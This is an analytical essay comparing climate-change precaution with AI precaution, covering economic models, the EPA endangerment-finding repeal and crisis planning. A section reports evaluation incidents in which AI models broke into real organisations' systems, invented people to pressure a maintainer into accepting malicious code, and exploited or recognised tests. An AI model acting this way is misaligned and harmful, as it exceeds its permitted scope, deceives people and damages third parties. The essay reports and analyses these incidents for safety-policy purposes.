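These results answer sceptics who say that nobody knows how much the planet will warm, but many sceptics argue instead that the models predict too much warming. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Endangerment Finding’s disqualifying systemic biases, part 1* cites figures in which the lower atmosphere warms 1.49 times as fast in the newer models as in observations. If the models overstated climate sensitivity by the same factor, the even chance of 1.5 or 4.5 °C would become roughly an even chance of 1 or 3 °C. With damage proportional to T², the expected damage would fall from 11.25 units to 5, well below the 9 units from a certain 3 °C. Such a bias, if real, would therefore be a reason to do less.

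The Competitive Enterprise Institute also objects that modellers adjust their models to fit twentieth-century surface temperatures, so a good fit doesn't show that the models can predict. This is a fair complaint about tests on old data, but the 2019 study scored each model on the years after the model was published, for which modellers had no data to fit. The mismatch higher in the atmosphere is a real problem for modellers, but it matters less for people and crops, which live at the surface.

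The difference between the two kinds of doubt came up in a short exchange at Econlib (2007). The economist Arnold Kling agreed with the writer Fred Pearce that distrust of climate models should make people worry more about both extremes, including the possibility that the models predict too little warming. Pearce's book describes how peat bogs might release huge amounts of methane or ice sheets might slide quickly into the sea. Bryan Caplan replied that people should treat every prediction of severe disaster with the utmost scepticism, because such predictions are almost always wrong.

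Caplan's rule closely resembles Bailey's complaint about failed predictions of doom. But a reader pointed out that some predicted disasters never happened because people heeded the warnings. Chemists in the 1970s who expected CFCs to destroy much of the ozone layer would count as failed doomsayers if judged only by the outcome. Kling's point, like minimax regret, favours caution only for someone who already knows that the bad extreme is much worse than the good extreme is good.

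### Weitzman's infinite loss and Nordhaus's reply

In 2009 Weitzman took the argument from uncertainty to its extreme by using a fat-tailed distribution, which does not cap warming at 4.5 °C as the previous example did. Under such a distribution, the probability of extreme warming may fall more slowly than the damage grows.

Suppose warming of 6 to 12 °C is an eighth as likely as warming of 3 to 6 °C, and that the probability falls to an eighth again with each further doubling. If damage is proportional to the cube of the warming, T, it is eight times as bad in each band as in the one before. Every band then adds the same amount to the expected damage, so the total has no limit. In general, if the chance of warming exceeding T is proportional to 1/Tᵃ and damage is proportional to Tᵇ, the expected damage is infinite whenever b is at least as large as a.

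Nobody thinks the Earth will warm by 96 °C, and people can't lose more than everything they have. Weitzman's own version therefore used welfare instead of money. He assumed that welfare falls without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero, so losing the last loaf of bread is infinitely bad. He also gave a reason to expect fat tails. When people have to estimate the spread of a bell curve from a few observations, they must allow for having guessed it too low, and the resulting curve has fatter tails than any bell curve with a known spread. This applies to climate change because scientists have only limited data on how the climate responds to so much carbon dioxide. Taken literally, Weitzman's result implies that people today should give up almost anything to secure a little more for the future.

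Weitzman did not take it literally, but he thought it showed that an economist who leaves out extreme outcomes may be leaving out what determines the answer, and that the usual arguments about discount rates matter less than they seem to.

Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but that the expected loss is infinite only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and welfare has to fall without limit as consumption nears zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any price to remove the tiniest chance of losing everything, yet people accept a small risk of death when they drive to the cinema. If there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be used again. Society would also have to be unable to learn and respond in time. Warming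 builds up over decades, so governments that found out in 2040 that climate sensitivity was 6 °C could still cut emissions faster, although the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries.

Nordhaus seems right about the infinity. But a floor doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on where the economist sets it, and nobody has data about that either. His point about learning is the most relevant to the argument from scale, which is partly a claim that people will not learn in time.

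The climatologist Judith Curry argues in *The case(?) for climate change alarmism* that scientists know too little to assign probabilities to future climates, or even to bound them with much confidence, and should describe possible scenarios instead. She prefers robust responses, which do tolerably well in many scenarios, to urgent ones that might fail and have side effects. She quotes an estimate by researchers at Sandia National Laboratories that a catastrophic outcome from climate change is more than forty thousand times as probable as one from an asteroid. Astronomers can count asteroids, but it's hard to see how anyone could know the probability of a climate catastrophe. Still, the lack of reliable probabilities doesn't show that the danger is small, and it leaves governments with no agreed way to weigh the scenarios.

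### Pindyck's attack on the combined models

*Integrated assessment models* such as DICE combine emissions, warming and damage in a single calculation. Governments have used them to estimate the *social cost of carbon*, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck asked what we can learn from these models about climate policy, and answered "Very little." He argued that modellers can get almost any result by changing the discount rate, that they had more or less made up the damage curves, and that the models are no use for assessing catastrophes, which matter most.

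Pindyck supported a price on carbon as a kind of insurance, and in 2019 he published another way to estimate what that price should be. He asked several hundred experts how likely climate change was to cut world output by 20% or more, and how much emissions would have to fall to prevent that. He deliberately did not ask what would cause the loss. The answers implied that the social cost of carbon was $200 a tonne or more, or $80 to $100 if he dropped the outliers and kept only the experts who felt confident.

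Pindyck's survey comes close to putting a price on a harm without a threat model. A similar survey could ask AI researchers for the chance of a great loss from AI and leave the causes open. But the experts Pindyck asked had spent years studying heat, crops, sea level and the other mechanisms that he let them leave out, and their answers still varied widely. A survey like this still depends on threat models, because they give the experts reasons for their answers.

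### The argument that needs no models

The closest precedent for the argument from scale is *Climate models and precautionary measures*, a one-page statement by Norman, Read and colleagues (2015). They noted that both sides in the climate debate were arguing about whether the models are accurate, and asked what the right policy would be if there were no reliable models at all.

Norman and colleagues argue that people should reduce emissions even while climate models are disputed. There is only one planet, so nobody can reverse a mistake that affects all of it. A large change to the atmosphere creates conditions that people have no experience of. In a fragile system that people don't understand well, the harm from a pollutant also rises faster than the dose. Whoever wants precautions therefore has to show that the effect is large, and then "the burden of proof of absence of harm" falls on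 those who deny the danger. Norman and colleagues think the effect of carbon dioxide has already been shown to be large, and that uncertainty about the rest strengthens the case for caution.

If we replace carbon dioxide with AI, this is very nearly the argument from scale. It justifies a costly precaution by the size of the change to a complex system, without forecasting any flood or drought. Nassim Taleb is one of the four authors, and the reasoning follows his work on ruin.

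The statement still depends on unstated knowledge. Scientists showed that the effect was large by measuring it. Before industry, the air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and it now contains more than 420. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that the level stayed below about 300 for the previous 800,000 years. Scientists also needed physics to show that carbon dioxide matters. The air contains much more argon than carbon dioxide, but argon doesn't trap heat, so a little more of it wouldn't be a concern.

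The claim that harm rises faster than the dose describes another convex curve. This is a reasonable assumption about pollution of a climate that farms and cities have grown up around. But whether it holds depends on the kind of system and the kind of change, so it doesn't follow from the size of the change.

Norman and colleagues also recommend an unusually simple precaution, which is to emit less so that the atmosphere stays nearer to conditions people know. But their statement doesn't indicate how quickly emissions should fall. Ending all fossil fuel use next month would cause famine, while cutting emissions by 1% a decade would achieve little. To choose a speed between these, a government has to estimate how much harm each option would cause and prevent, and those estimates require the disputed models.

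#### Whether climate change threatens ruin

Taleb and his colleagues had made the same point more briefly in their paper on precaution, arguing that people who are sceptical of climate models should want more precaution. Curry, who is sceptical of the models but wants less precaution, wrote "Ouch" after quoting the line on her blog.

Curry replies that climate change isn't a problem of ruin. Warming varies by region and has winners as well as losers, so she regards the global risk as a sum of regional ones. A new ice age would arguably be worse, and even ice sheets eventually retreat. She thinks urgent worldwide emissions cuts make sense only if people face ruin, and that otherwise they would do better to adapt, which helps vulnerable regions now and protects them against many kinds of danger.

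She is right to challenge the argument on this point, because the burden of proof shifts only if the possible harm is irreversible and very widespread. But her case that climate change stays short of ruin relies on evidence about its effects this century, so she also has to trust forecasts to some extent. And if rising seas flood land in Bangladesh and the ice sheets take ten thousand years to regrow, the loss is permanent for the people who live there.

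The two sides also disagree about which policy counts as leaving nature alone, so they could agree to put the burden of proof on whoever interferes and still argue about who that is. Curry takes Taleb's distrust of added interventions as a warning against both energy restrictions and *geoengineering*, which means deliberately altering the climate to cool it. The warning fits geoengineering much better, because spraying particles into the upper atmosphere adds a disturbance, while burning less coal removes one. But Curry has a point about what replaces the coal, since a new energy system needs mines, dams and power lines on a huge scale.

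### Targets in place of estimates

Governments acted while economists still disagreed about the damage curve, mostly by setting a limit and then using models to work out how to stay within it.

Nordhaus was one of the first people to mention the 2 °C limit. In 1975 he observed that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years. He appealed to the limits of human experience, much as Norman and colleagues did forty years later. The European Union's environment ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit in 1996. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C.

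A temperature limit lets governments act without estimating damage in dollars, but they still need physical models to turn it into a limit on emissions. The IPCC calculated in 2021 that people could emit about 1,350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and have an even chance of staying below 2 °C. For an 83% chance, they could emit only 900 billion. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, so the smaller budget would run out about eleven years sooner. Governments can use these figures to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of exceeding the limit.

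Until 2009, British officials valued a tonne of carbon dioxide by the damage it would do, using figures based on Stern's review. By July of that year, Parliament had passed a law to cut emissions by at least 80% by 2050, and the Department of Energy and Climate Change replaced the damage estimates with the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet the country's targets. For emissions outside the European carbon market, that cost was £60 a tonne in 2020, within a range of £30 to £90. For all emissions, it was £70 in 2030 and £200 in 2050. A home insulation scheme that saved carbon at £45 a tonne in 2020 was therefore worth doing, while one that cost £150 a tonne probably wasn't, unless it had other benefits.

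This approach gives every department the same price without requiring them to agree on what will happen by 2100. Departments can't use that price to judge whether the target is a good one, because the price is derived from the target. After Britain adopted a target of net zero emissions, officials raised the value for 2030 to £280 a tonne, more than three times the old figure even after inflation. They did so because the target had changed, not because they had found that a tonne of emissions did three times the damage.

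Economists have also tried to choose a policy without picking a single model. Stephen DeCanio, Charles Manski and Alan Sanstad (2022) applied the rule of minimax regret to a set of climate models and a range of discount rates. Their analysis favoured a low discount rate of 2% a year, and policies that kept warming below 2 °C for most of the weights they gave to costs and damage. So someone who can't decide between Stern and Nordhaus might still have a reason for fairly strict emissions cuts. But the method needs figures from every model on the list, so it can't account for a harm that all the experts have missed.

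### Doubt as a reason to stop regulating

The United States recently used doubt about climate models for the opposite purpose. Johansson (2026) explains in *GHG Standards Repeal* that the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must therefore regulate them in vehicle exhaust if it finds that they contribute to pollution reasonably expected to endanger health or welfare. The EPA made this *endangerment finding* for six gases in December 2009.

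The law doesn't require certainty, but it puts the first burden on the regulator. In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to withdraw the endangerment finding, in part because it no longer trusted the science. According to Harvey and Waldman, the EPA warned in its proposal that the data behind climate models "may be based on inaccurate assumptions". Earthjustice's *A Legal Analysis of the Trump EPA’s Plan*, written by opponents of the change, quotes two further complaints, that the IPCC's reports were "unduly pessimistic" and that there was "insufficient reliable information" to keep the finding.

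These complaints support different conclusions. If the reports are too pessimistic, expected damage is lower and there is less reason to regulate. If the information is merely unreliable, expected damage is higher under a convex damage curve. Norman and colleagues also started from unreliable models but concluded that emissions should fall. The EPA reached the opposite conclusion because it assumed that whoever wants to regulate must prove the case for it.

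For evidence, the agency relied on the Department of Energy's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), written by five scientists whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen. *A Critical Review* concluded that warming appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. Two later findings undermined this part of the agency's case. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. According to a timeline from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, a federal court found in January 2026 that the five scientists' group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views.

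The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 but dropped the attack on climate science, according to Guillén and Chemnick's *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (2026). The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress never clearly gave the agency power over the global climate.

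The EPA also uses climate models to argue that the rules are futile. Assuming the models are valid, it estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by 0.037 °C and sea-level rise by 1.4 centimetres by 2100. It compares the first figure with the variation in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025, which was almost four times as large. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA’s Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that the agency is still disputing climate science and has only moved the dispute into its legal arguments.

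The futility argument has a more basic flaw, which is that it could be made about every source in a group that together produces all the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2009 the EPA put American vehicles at 4.3% of the total, and about 23 sources of that size would account for all of it, even if none made a noticeable difference alone. The comparison with recent variation doesn't help, since temperatures go up and down from year to year while a reduction in warming lasts. A better version of the argument is that American cuts achieve little unless other countries make them too. Any precaution against a global danger faces this difficulty, but the usual remedy is an agreement with the other countries.

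Estimates of what climate policy costs are no more certain than estimates of climate damage. President Trump announced that the repeal would save $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick found in the agency's own analysis that extra spending on fuel, repairs and other items would come to almost $1.5 trillion, not counting any harm to health or the climate. With a lower forecast for fuel prices, the same analysis shows a net saving of $250 billion. People who reject climate policy because its models are uncertain have to rely on similarly uncertain models to estimate its cost.

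Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington the day it was published, and 24 states followed in March. In September the EPA also repealed most of its limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which led to separate lawsuits. By early December 2026 the court had not made a final decision in either dispute. The vehicle case depends largely on what Congress meant by "air pollution", so the judges could settle it without ruling on how much scientific doubt a regulator may accept.

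## Where AI resembles climate change and where it differs

Anyone who cites climate policy as a precedent for slowing AI has to show that the two cases are alike in the ways that made precaution reasonable. The likeness is patchy:

| Feature | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured disturbance | Carbon dioxide in the air, up by half since before industry | Computing power and test scores, which don't measure change in society |
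| Basic mechanism | Greenhouse gases trap heat | AI models sometimes break limits to finish a task; experts dispute the later steps to a catastrophe |
| Direction of harm | All the main estimates point to warming | Serious forecasts range from extinction to great prosperity |
| One quantity to reduce | Greenhouse gas emissions | No close equivalent |
| Dose and damage | More gas brings more warming; economists dispute the cost | Some newer models misbehave more than older ones, others less |
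| Reversibility | Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries | Companies can withdraw a model they host, but not downloaded copies |
| Time to learn | Decades | Perhaps years or months |
| Benefits forgone | Cheap fuel, which often has substitutes | The uses of AI itself, such as medical research |

The harm from AI is harder to separate from the benefit than the harm from carbon emissions is. Carbon dioxide is a by-product, and a family that wants a warm house doesn't much mind whether a gas boiler or a heat pump warms it, so a government can cut emissions and keep most of the benefit. With AI, the ability that makes a model useful is often the ability that people fear. A model that finds flaws in banking software can help the bank repair them or help a thief exploit them. A limit on what AI can do is therefore more like a limit on energy than a limit on emissions. The nearest equivalent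 to clean energy would be a model that is just as capable but always stays within the limits people set, and developers don't yet know how to guarantee that.

Disagreement about whether AI's effects will be good or bad is also a problem. The ministers of 1992 disagreed about how much the planet would warm, but they could all support lower emissions. A minister who expects AI to end in catastrophe wants to slow it down, while one who expects it to cure most diseases wants to speed it up. A compromise might leave them with the present pace, which neither of them chose.

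### Less time to learn

The row on time best supports the argument from scale. Climate scientists have had decades to study the same few gases. If AI researchers needed two years to establish whether a kind of model is dangerous, and companies replaced their models every six months, their answer would be about a model four generations old.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by about a hundred experts, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do might leave them unprepared or even make it impossible to limit the damage. The 2026 edition adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. For example, officials might still be enforcing a testing rule written for chatbots when most companies use AI agents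 that work unsupervised for days.

Speed makes both halves of the dilemma worse. It leaves less time to gather evidence, which is a reason to act early, but it also means early rules go out of date sooner. Like Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the dilemma is a reason not to wait for conclusive proof, but not a reason to prefer a costly measure to a cheap one. A cheap measure is also easier to abandon if it fails.

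The 2025 edition describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Companies or governments can agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. In both cases somebody has to decide what would count as evidence, which is difficult even for a danger that people have named and studied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the dangers from the company's own models, includes a threshold for AI that automates research into AI. Such a threshold is much less useful if people can't agree whether a model has crossed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked that part of the report with access to a great deal of unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July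 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether anything can stand in for carbon dioxide

Norman and colleagues could argue from the size of a disturbance because scientists had measured it. The obvious candidates for a similar measurement in AI are computing power and models' test scores.

Computing power is fairly easy to measure, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and some AI rules already use it as a threshold. But it is a less reliable guide to harm than carbon emissions are. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever its source, while the same chips can train a model to forecast the weather or to break into computers.

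Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. Suppose a law caps the computing power that a company may use to train a model, and better methods halve the amount needed every year. After three years, a company could train a model under the cap that would originally have required eight times the limit. The 2026 edition of the safety report says that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A cap on initial training would miss those gains. Computing power clearly still matters, though, because developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

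Capability tests come closer to measuring what people worry about, but they measure it poorly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model solves every problem on a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. According to the 2026 safety report, it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. Climate measurements don't have this last problem, because carbon dioxide absorbs the same amount of heat whether or not anyone is measuring it.

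Even a perfect test would measure what AI can do, not what it has done to society. Capability is more like unburned coal than carbon dioxide in the air, since a model affects society only when people use it. A closer match for carbon dioxide would be the share of a country's work and decisions that people have handed over to AI. If officials tracked that share, they could say how far the change had gone and how fast it was happening, which is what premise 1 is about, but not whether a higher share was worse.

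### Cowen's demand for a mathematical model

On the EconTalk podcast in 2023, Cowen told the economist Russ Roberts that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case, using a mathematical model like those available for climate change and Covid. Others can inspect the assumptions of those models and test their predictions against data. Cowen had asked well-informed people for a comparable model of how AI would end the world, but after about twenty years of warnings he had not found one.

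The argument from scale falls even further short of his demand than the people he was criticising do, because they at least have a story that someone could turn into equations.

One reply is that such a model already exists. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project divides the catastrophe into causal steps: somebody builds an AI system that can plan and act strategically, the system's goals turn out to be wrong, it does great damage once it is in use, and people can't recover from the damage. Experts can then estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it. In a made-up example, one expert estimates 80%, 40%, 50% and 40%, which gives a 6.4% chance of catastrophe, and another estimates 90%, 60%, 70% and 60%, which gives about 23%. They could see that they differ most about the system's goals and about recovery, and argue about those, but multiplying their guesses doesn't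 make the guesses more accurate.

Defenders of this approach also say that equations suit only some of the steps. Nobody has a trusted mathematical model of whether China and the United States will go to war over Taiwan, so governments use war games and expert judgement, and few people conclude from this that the danger is imaginary. Covid forecasts combined calculations of how infection spreads with guesses about how people would behave, and many of those guesses were wrong.

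A model that nobody trusts adds little. After the podcast, an enthusiast built a simulation in which AI alignment improved at first, then rapidly worsened once the systems' skill at deception exceeded people's ability to oversee them. The enthusiast sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not real evidence. That seems right, because anyone who assumes that deception will overtake oversight can build a simulation that shows it.

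#### A model in which growth brings extinction closer

Economists have since written more careful models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) (the title uses a slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe) works through several scenarios of growth and extinction. In one of them, AI takes over, does nothing to reduce existential risks, and makes the economy grow faster. The risk of extinction rises with consumption, and humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is

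ET = √(π / 2εg)

where g is the growth rate and ε (epsilon) is the strength of the link between consumption and risk. The same formula results if the yearly risk starts at zero and reaches εgt after t years. Some made-up values show how it behaves:

| Growth rate | Expected lifespan if ε = 0.01 | Expected lifespan if ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 72 years | 724 years |
| 30% a year | 23 years | 229 years |

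This is close to a mathematical version of the argument from scale. In the scenario, faster growth brings extinction nearer, and the cause need not be specified. But the scenario assumes this link, and nobody has data from which to estimate ε. A critic who expects richer societies to be safer could make ε negative.

*The Economics of p(doom)* is more useful for showing what a decision about AI depends on. It examines how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for faster growth, which depends on θ (theta), a measure of aversion to risk. If θ is above 1, the planner should accept very little risk, however fast the economy would grow, because the welfare people can get from consumption has an upper limit and even unlimited consumption can't make up for a substantial chance of extinction. If θ is 1 or below, the planner should accept much more risk, and faster growth raises the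 amount. Two economists who agreed about every fact could therefore still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they chose different values of θ.

This model meets Cowen's request for equations but not his request for a test against data. There are no past human extinctions to test it on, but climate scientists didn't have to wait for 5 °C of warming to test their models, because they could compare predictions with the first degree of warming. People can similarly test single steps of the story about AI, for instance by checking how often an AI model does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic takes roughly this approach to the danger of misaligned models. It breaks the argument that the risk is low into separate claims, such as that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and gives evidence for each. A critic can challenge one of these claims with a new experiment.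 One weakness Anthropic lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case tests on today's models would be a poor guide to the next ones.

### How much of a mechanism AI has

When governments signed the climate convention in 1992, they understood the greenhouse effect but had no forecast that everyone trusted. Climate policy is therefore a good precedent for acting on a known mechanism before anyone can say how much harm it will do, but a much weaker one for acting without a known mechanism. How far it supports precaution against AI depends on how much people now know about the ways AI causes harm, which they learned a good deal about in 2026.

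Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company searched. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

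Of the three models involved, the oldest identified its target as real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers it was using was in 2026, the correct year. The newest model stopped when it identified its target as real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

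Anthropic at first judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, which the original search missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

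The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw worse behaviour in fewer runs. It deliberately gave models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to its *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

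Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all. That is about one run in five, compared with six in 141,006 in Anthropic's own search. The difference suggests that the conditions of use matter enormously, and that nobody should quote a single rate of misbehaviour for AI. The figures can't be used to compare how dangerous the models are, because the tests gave them very different opportunities.

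#### Whether the models thought it was a game

One natural objection is that a model that believes it is in a simulation isn't trying to hurt anyone, much as a flight student who crashes a simulator hasn't killed any passengers. AISI admits that the evidence about what Mythos 5 believed is mixed, and that it set up some of the tasks wrongly, which made them seem impossible to solve within the rules.

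*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by replaying the scenario in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but for reasons that didn't hold up. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This makes the objection much weaker, because the student in the simulator is harmless only in that he knows where he is, and a student who decided that any awkward flight must be a simulation would endanger passengers.

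The case for AI precaution now has part of a mechanism. A capable system with a hard task and few barriers may break rules and deceive people to finish the task, without any wish to do harm. This mechanism is less complete and less consistent than the greenhouse effect. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the open air just as it does in a laboratory, but an AI model's behaviour can change with its instructions, its safeguards and the next round of training. The incidents also stopped far short of catastrophe. A break-in at one company would become a disaster for a whole society only with further steps, such as damage that spreads faster than people can contain it.

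#### Dose and damage

More carbon dioxide means more warming, but the incidents show no such simple relation between AI capability and misbehaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Yet when AISI (2026) investigated the July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. The newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they might have behaved better only because they recognised the test.

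Expected harm could rise even if attacks became less frequent, because more capable models can do more damage per attack. If a new model attacked a tenth as often but did twenty times as much harm each time, the expected harm would double. Nobody has measured the attack rate or the harm per attack outside a few kinds of test.

The most informative judgement about the present risk comes from a METR review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's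 internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and would have been unlikely to use its veto to make the conclusions harsher.

This kind of reassurance is temporary. Parents may be right that their son is too short to reach the pills in the bathroom cabinet, but he will grow. AI capabilities are growing quickly, and METR's staff find them harder to measure than before, so waiting until the danger is obvious would be a poor plan. That is a reason for precaution, and in some ways a more pressing one than governments had in 1992. But it depends on a threat model, just as the parents know which cabinet to lock because they know the pills could hurt their son.

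## Preparations that need no named threat

Those parents can also keep a first-aid kit, which will help whether their son swallows pills, falls off a wall or does something they never thought of. According to premise 5, some precaution against AI similarly reduces harms that nobody has named, and does less harm than it prevents. If such a precaution exists, it may be one that allows AI development to continue.

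Governments usually prepare for disasters by ranking them and planning for the ones at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how this failed in Britain. An influenza pandemic headed the country's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. That was close to the threat that arrived, but officials who had planned for flu were not ready for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

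### Plans that hold up in many futures

*Robust decision making* is a method for people who can't agree on a forecast. They start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. In Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the main example is a water agency in Southern California. Its 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but the plan took no account of climate change. Two years later, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, helped the agency test it:

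1. **List the options and the uncertainties.** The agency wanted to avoid both high costs and water shortages. It was unsure about the future climate, the price of imported water and whether its own recycling projects would succeed.
2. **Run the options through many futures.** The researchers used a computer model to see how the 2005 plan would perform until 2030 under 200 different sets of assumptions.
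3. **Find where each option fails.** The plan cost at least 20% more than expected in about 120 of the 200 cases. These failures had a common pattern: rainfall dropped by a tenth or more, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. The plan coped fairly well unless all three happened together.
4. **Choose what holds up.** The researchers compared the plan with several alternatives, and the agency weighed their performance against how hard they would be to carry out.
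5. **Set signs that trigger a revision.** Every five years, the agency would compare expected supply with expected demand and take further action if the gap had grown too large.

Adding the five-yearly check to the same early investments made the biggest difference, cutting the number of expensive cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle more water and store more for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. These counts aren't probabilities, because the 200 cases needn't be equally likely. But they helped the agency win support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change. Erdil and Kokotajlo might similarly agree on some preparations for AI without first settling how likely an intelligence explosion is.

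The computer model could test the plan only against uncertainties someone had put into it. The five-yearly check is more general. If an earthquake broke an aqueduct or a new industry used far more water than expected, the gap would grow and the agency would respond, even though neither event was on its list. The agency didn't have to name the threat because it knew exactly what it had to protect, the water supply.

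The Netherlands plans for floods on a similar principle. The Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management* explains that the Dutch keep several strategies ready and prefer measures they can adjust. For example, they protect the coast by adding sand, and can change the amount each time. Since 2017 a group of experts has watched eight indicators for signs that the strategy needs to change. One sign was that sea-level rise might be accelerating, and in 2019 the responsible minister started a research programme to investigate. The government also reviews the whole strategy every six years.

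This timetable suits the sea better than it suits AI. If a government had reviewed its AI policy in December 2020 and again in December 2026, the second review would have come four years after the release of ChatGPT. A plan that relies on warning signs works only if people can notice the sign, agree on what it means and act before the harm arrives. Preparations of this kind can achieve less the faster AI changes society, unless governments also review them more often.

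### A trial of the method for AI

Mengesha and colleagues apply robust decision making to government preparations for an AI crisis. They consider many possible crises instead of trying to predict one, and ask what a government would have to be able to do in each and which of those abilities it would need most often.

The researchers began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, a small group using AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each kind, they varied three yes-or-no features. For a cyberattack, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The three features give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a scenario to fit each one. This kept them from collecting many versions of the same scenario, which was a fault in an American list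 of 15 disaster scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

Next they list 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, they ask whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could put it together in time without preparing, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate the capability's effectiveness and its harmful side effects, each on a scale from 1 to 3.

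A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, depending on what it cares about most:

| Rule | When a capability counts as worth having in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least somewhat, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least somewhat, and costs only money and effort |
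| Load-bearing | It helps at least somewhat, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

Most of the rules gave a similar ranking. Nearly all put two measures at or near the top: getting the right institutions working, and acting jointly with other countries. If that result holds, a government could start on both before it decides how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead agency for each type of crisis and checking which contacts the government already has with AI companies and allies. Both steps are cheap, and neither seems likely to do much harm.

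But the agreement is partly built into the rules, since four of the five accept any capability that helps at least somewhat. The fifth, "decisive only", is stricter, and its result differed. Getting institutions working was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability. So the preparations that help most often may not be the ones that stop a disaster.

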